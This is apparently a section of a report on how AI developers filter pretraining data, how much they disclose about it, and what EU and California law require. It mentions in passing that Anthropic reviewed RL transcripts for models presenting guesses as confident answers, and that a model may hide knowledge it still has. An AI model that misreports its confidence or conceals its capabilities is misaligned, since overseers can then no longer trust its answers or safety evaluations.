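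Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a more detailed account. Beam is an open-weight model that has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The company started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It then used small classifiers to pick out pages on mathematics, code, and other science and engineering, and divided the rest into English and other languages.

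Reflection AI separated the technical pages because the usual filtering rules damage them. It calculated that the rules DeepMind wrote for Gopher would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text in Beam's training data, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Language models helped in two ways. First, a judge model with a handwritten prompt for each subject graded thousands of random documents from 0 to 4. The company used these grades to compare possible rules, such as a minimum length:

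efficiency = (mean grade after the rule − mean grade before it) / share of tokens removed

Suppose the mean grade is 2.0. A rule that removes 20 percent of the text and raises the mean to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5. A rule that removes 5 percent and raises the mean to 2.1 has an efficiency of 2.0, so it raises the mean more per token removed. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The researchers inspected the documents that each leading rule would remove, chose one rule, and repeated the search on the remaining text. They therefore used the judge's grades to help choose the rules, but filtered the text with the rules themselves.

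Second, a language model labeled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, and the company trained a small classifier on the labels. It used similar classifiers for code and for science. The table shows how many trillions of tokens remained after each step:

| Web text | Before filtering | Without near-duplicates | After rules | After classifiers | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
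| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (none used) | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Other science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English text | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

The report also explains how the company chose the threshold for English text. It sorted the text into 20 equal bands by quality and trained models of different sizes on the best bands. The smallest models did best with the top three bands and the largest with the top six. Because the final training run would be much longer than any of these tests, the company kept the top nine, or 45 percent. In its small experiments, it reduced the amount of available text in proportion to the length of training, so that the models repeated text about as often as Beam would. This avoids the usual bias of small experiments towards strict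 filters.

Reflection AI also published some evidence of accuracy. The judge's verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 with the correct labels on a small set of difficult documents, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. On the same set, the small classifier ranked a good document above a bad one 91 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for DCLM's classifier and 52 percent for FineWeb-Edu's, which is barely better than chance. The comparison favors the company's classifier because the company picked the documents and decided which ones were good. A fastText classifier trained on the same labels as the small classifier reached 75 percent, so the labels explain only part of the small classifier's advantage over DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's.

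The account describes the judge as "a strong LLM" and the prompt as handwritten, but it doesn't name the model or include the prompt's text. Another developer could copy the procedure but would have to write a new definition of quality.

### Partial accounts

Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a system that labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, among other things. The company used the labels to filter documents and decide how to mix them. In the report, Alibaba does not disclose whether the labels came from a large model following instructions or from a distilled classifier.

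Developers could have labeled all their training data with an instructed model, though it would have taken a lot of computation. By the earlier rule of thumb, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 4.2 × 10²³ operations to read 30 trillion tokens. Training the largest Qwen3 model, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, on 36 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁴. Labeling 30 trillion tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model would therefore have added about 9 percent to the computation used for training.

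OpenAI disclosed less about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It wrote that it had reused GPT-4o's filters for CBRN content, but did not say how the filters worked or how much they removed.

### System cards for closed models

The main sources on the training data of closed models are system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its testing and safeguards, and the summaries that European law requires. Both usually cover filtering only briefly.

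OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it filters data to maintain quality, lower risk and reduce personal information. It also uses "safety classifiers" to limit harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors. The passage on training data doesn't explain what kind of classifiers these are.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), which covers a newer model, is only slightly more specific. OpenAI says its screening for illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and model-based classifiers. The word "may" means the list doesn't confirm that OpenAI used any particular method. The company mentions quality filtering several times but never describes how it works. It states that its disclosures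 about the types and quantities of data also apply to later releases of the model, which should include GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also attributes some of the model's better alignment to changes in its pretraining data. These could have involved removing text, adding text or changing the proportions. Tice and colleagues got better results from adding text than from removing it, so a filter may not have been responsible for the improvement.

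Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has one sentence on filtering, in which Anthropic writes that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". The *Claude Fable 5* system card has the same phrase. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on that release, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

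The "Training data review" section of the Opus 5 card covers reinforcement learning rather than document filtering. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic looked for bad habits in these attempts, such as presenting a guess as a confident answer. Tools based on an earlier Claude model summarized about 1.5 million attempts, then Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. The section shows that Anthropic can review training records with language models on a large scale, but not that it selects pretraining text this way.

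#### What "classifier" leaves open

A "classifier" could be a fastText model, a small transformer trained on human labels, a distilled classifier, or a large model that follows a written policy. Only the large model is an instructed filter, though the distilled classifier also involves written instructions.

It is reasonable to suspect that the leading companies use language models at least to label examples, because the method is affordable and other developers of large models have documented using it. Anthropic tried it for CBRN content in its 2025 experiments, although Wei's later statement suggests that the company doesn't rely on filtering to prevent misuse in that area. None of this shows what kind of filter Anthropic used on Opus 5's training data.

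This table compares what readers know about four sets of training data:

| | FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 | Beam | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judged text | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama 2 | An unnamed language model | Unknown, if there was one |
| Instruction | Printed in full | Mentioned, not printed | Mentioned, not printed | Unknown |
| Threshold | 3 out of 5 | Not given | Top 45% of English text left after the rules | Unknown |
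| Share kept | About 9% of FineWeb | Not given | About 9% of web text in the four groups above | Unknown |
| Accuracy | F1 of 82% against the judge's grades | Not given | Kappa of 0.82 for the judge on difficult pages | Unknown |

### A survey of 55 reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied how developers describe the removal of harmful text, before running their experiment on which groups of people filters remove. They gathered technical reports on models that ranked well on six public leaderboards, added papers that those reports cited, and ended up with 55. They then searched each one for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted the methods into eight categories:

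| Category | Method | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Choose pages by an outside signal, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Keep text that resembles trusted sources | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a classifier rates as harmful | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
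| Rule-based | Remove text that contains listed words or fails other rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Address blocklist | Remove listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Have people choose websites or label examples | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5, Llama 3 |

The survey has no separate category for filters that follow written instructions. Meta used Llama 2 to judge the quality of web pages for Llama 3, but the survey covers harm rather than quality, so it lists Llama 3 under "safety policy".

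Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten more models whose reports mention no harm filter: Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova and Reka. A developer could have used a filter without describing it. Alpaca and Zephyr are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining data to filter. GPT-4 seems to be listed by mistake, since OpenAI's 2023 report describes removing erotic text with classifiers and a word list.

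According to the survey, developers became more open about their filters and then less so. The developers of early models such as BERT didn't consider harmful text in their data. Later developers built and published specific filters, and the C4 collection is available both filtered and unfiltered. More recently, with exceptions such as Dolma and RedPajama, most developers have stopped releasing their filtering scripts and results. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content. Stranisci and Hardmeier observe that developers still use standard documentation templates in recent reports but fill them with generic descriptions.

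The survey credits a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models with starting the open period, but the survey's main example of that period, C4, dates from 2019. The sample also mixes academic projects with commercial products, so part of the decline may come from companies making up more of the later leaderboards. The system cards of 2026 disclose little, which is consistent with the trend, but Beam's report shows that a company can still publish much more.

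### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, even if the model is free and open-source. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires a list of sources but very little about filters. According to the notice, this is deliberate and meant to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

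The form has a section on removing content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist material. Developers only have to describe their measures in general terms, and the instructions give blocklists, keywords and model-based classifiers as examples. The instructions explicitly exclude data selection meant to make a model more capable, so this section doesn't cover a quality filter like FineWeb-Edu's. It also appears to leave out most filters for hazardous knowledge, because material such as a published paper on growing viruses is normally legal, even if a developer would rather keep it out of a model.

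Other parts of the form leave similar gaps. A developer has to identify the AI models that wrote synthetic training text, but not those that cleaned or labeled data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't have to reveal whether any of them also judged web pages. The form asks for the amount of data after processing, in three broad ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It doesn't ask for the amount before processing, so readers can't work out what share the developer removed.

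In one question that touches on ordinary filtering, the European Commission asks developers that used only part of a large public dataset for their general approach to selecting that part. OpenAI's entry for Common Crawl is a single sentence confirming that the training data includes text from it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI mentions filtering for quality and safety, but only in general terms.

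Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades the published summaries for transparency and usefulness in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seem to need one but don't have one:

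| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Each grade covers a whole summary, so a summary could earn a high grade without explaining how its developer filtered for quality. The grades mainly show that small open projects can meet a standard that much richer companies do not.

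California's Assembly Bill 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers had to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026, and must do so before each new release or substantial modification. The text published by FindLaw requires them to state whether they did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data, and for what purpose. A company could apparently comply by writing that it filtered its data to improve quality and safety.

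The California Senate Judiciary Committee had summarized the bill as requiring "a description" of any cleaning, which would have demanded more than a statement of whether the data was cleaned. The newsletter commentary *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes the law for requiring precise details on minor matters, such as when a dataset was first used, but not on dangerous material or the steps taken to filter it.

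### Reasons for secrecy and disclosure

Competition is the simplest reason for secrecy. In Reflection AI's tests, a developer filtering English web text with DCLM's classifier would have needed about 35 percent more computing power than one using Reflection's own classifier to train a model that predicted general web text equally well. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 graphics processors for almost four weeks, so that advantage could be worth a lot of money. A rival with the prompt and the labels could gain the same advantage at almost no cost.

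Developers may also withhold details because of copyright, although this is an inference. The European Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A detailed record of which publishers' pages passed the filter could also help them. If the filter rated a newspaper's articles among the best text in the collection, the newspaper could cite that as evidence of their value.

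Disclosure can also help spammers and others who want to get around a filter. For hazardous knowledge, the list of removed documents is probably more sensitive than the filter's instruction, because an attacker could use it to locate the text that O'Brien and colleagues expect to be hard to find.

Anthropic mentions similar concerns when it explains how it reports on alignment. It asked a Claude model to review the alignment assessment in the Opus 5 card, and told the reviewer that it wanted to be as open as possible without revealing competitively sensitive information or drawing attention to ways of misusing Opus 5. These remarks are about the alignment assessment, so they don't establish why the account of the training data is so short.

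The case for disclosure is strongest where outsiders can find mistakes that a developer missed or had no reason to look for. Researchers could measure how C4's word list affected African American English because the list was public and they could compare the text before and after filtering. Outsiders can't run that test on GPT-6 Astra's data. They can question the model in different dialects, but a poor answer could come from the filter, the original web crawl or later training.

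Secrecy about filters also makes safety claims hard to check. If a developer announces that it has filtered out weapons knowledge, an auditor can test the model, but a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is missing or the model has learned not to reveal it. The difference matters because knowledge the model only withholds is easier to extract. Researchers also need details of the filter to repeat the experiment and check whether the filter caused an improvement.

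Much of this information would reveal little to competitors or attackers. Reflection AI published error rates for a small program that detects pages of scanned documents on which text-recognition software got stuck repeating text. The program has 89.5 percent precision and 92 percent recall, and wrongly flags 0.06 percent of clean pages. If every other page counts as clean, readers can calculate from these figures that about one page in 180 has the fault, without seeing the program or any of the pages it removed.

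A developer could publish the same figures for a weapons filter, along with the share of text it removed from each subject, while keeping the instruction and the flagged documents secret. Outsiders could then estimate how much harmless biology the filter had removed. They would still have to trust the developer's labels unless an independent auditor could examine a sample in confidence.
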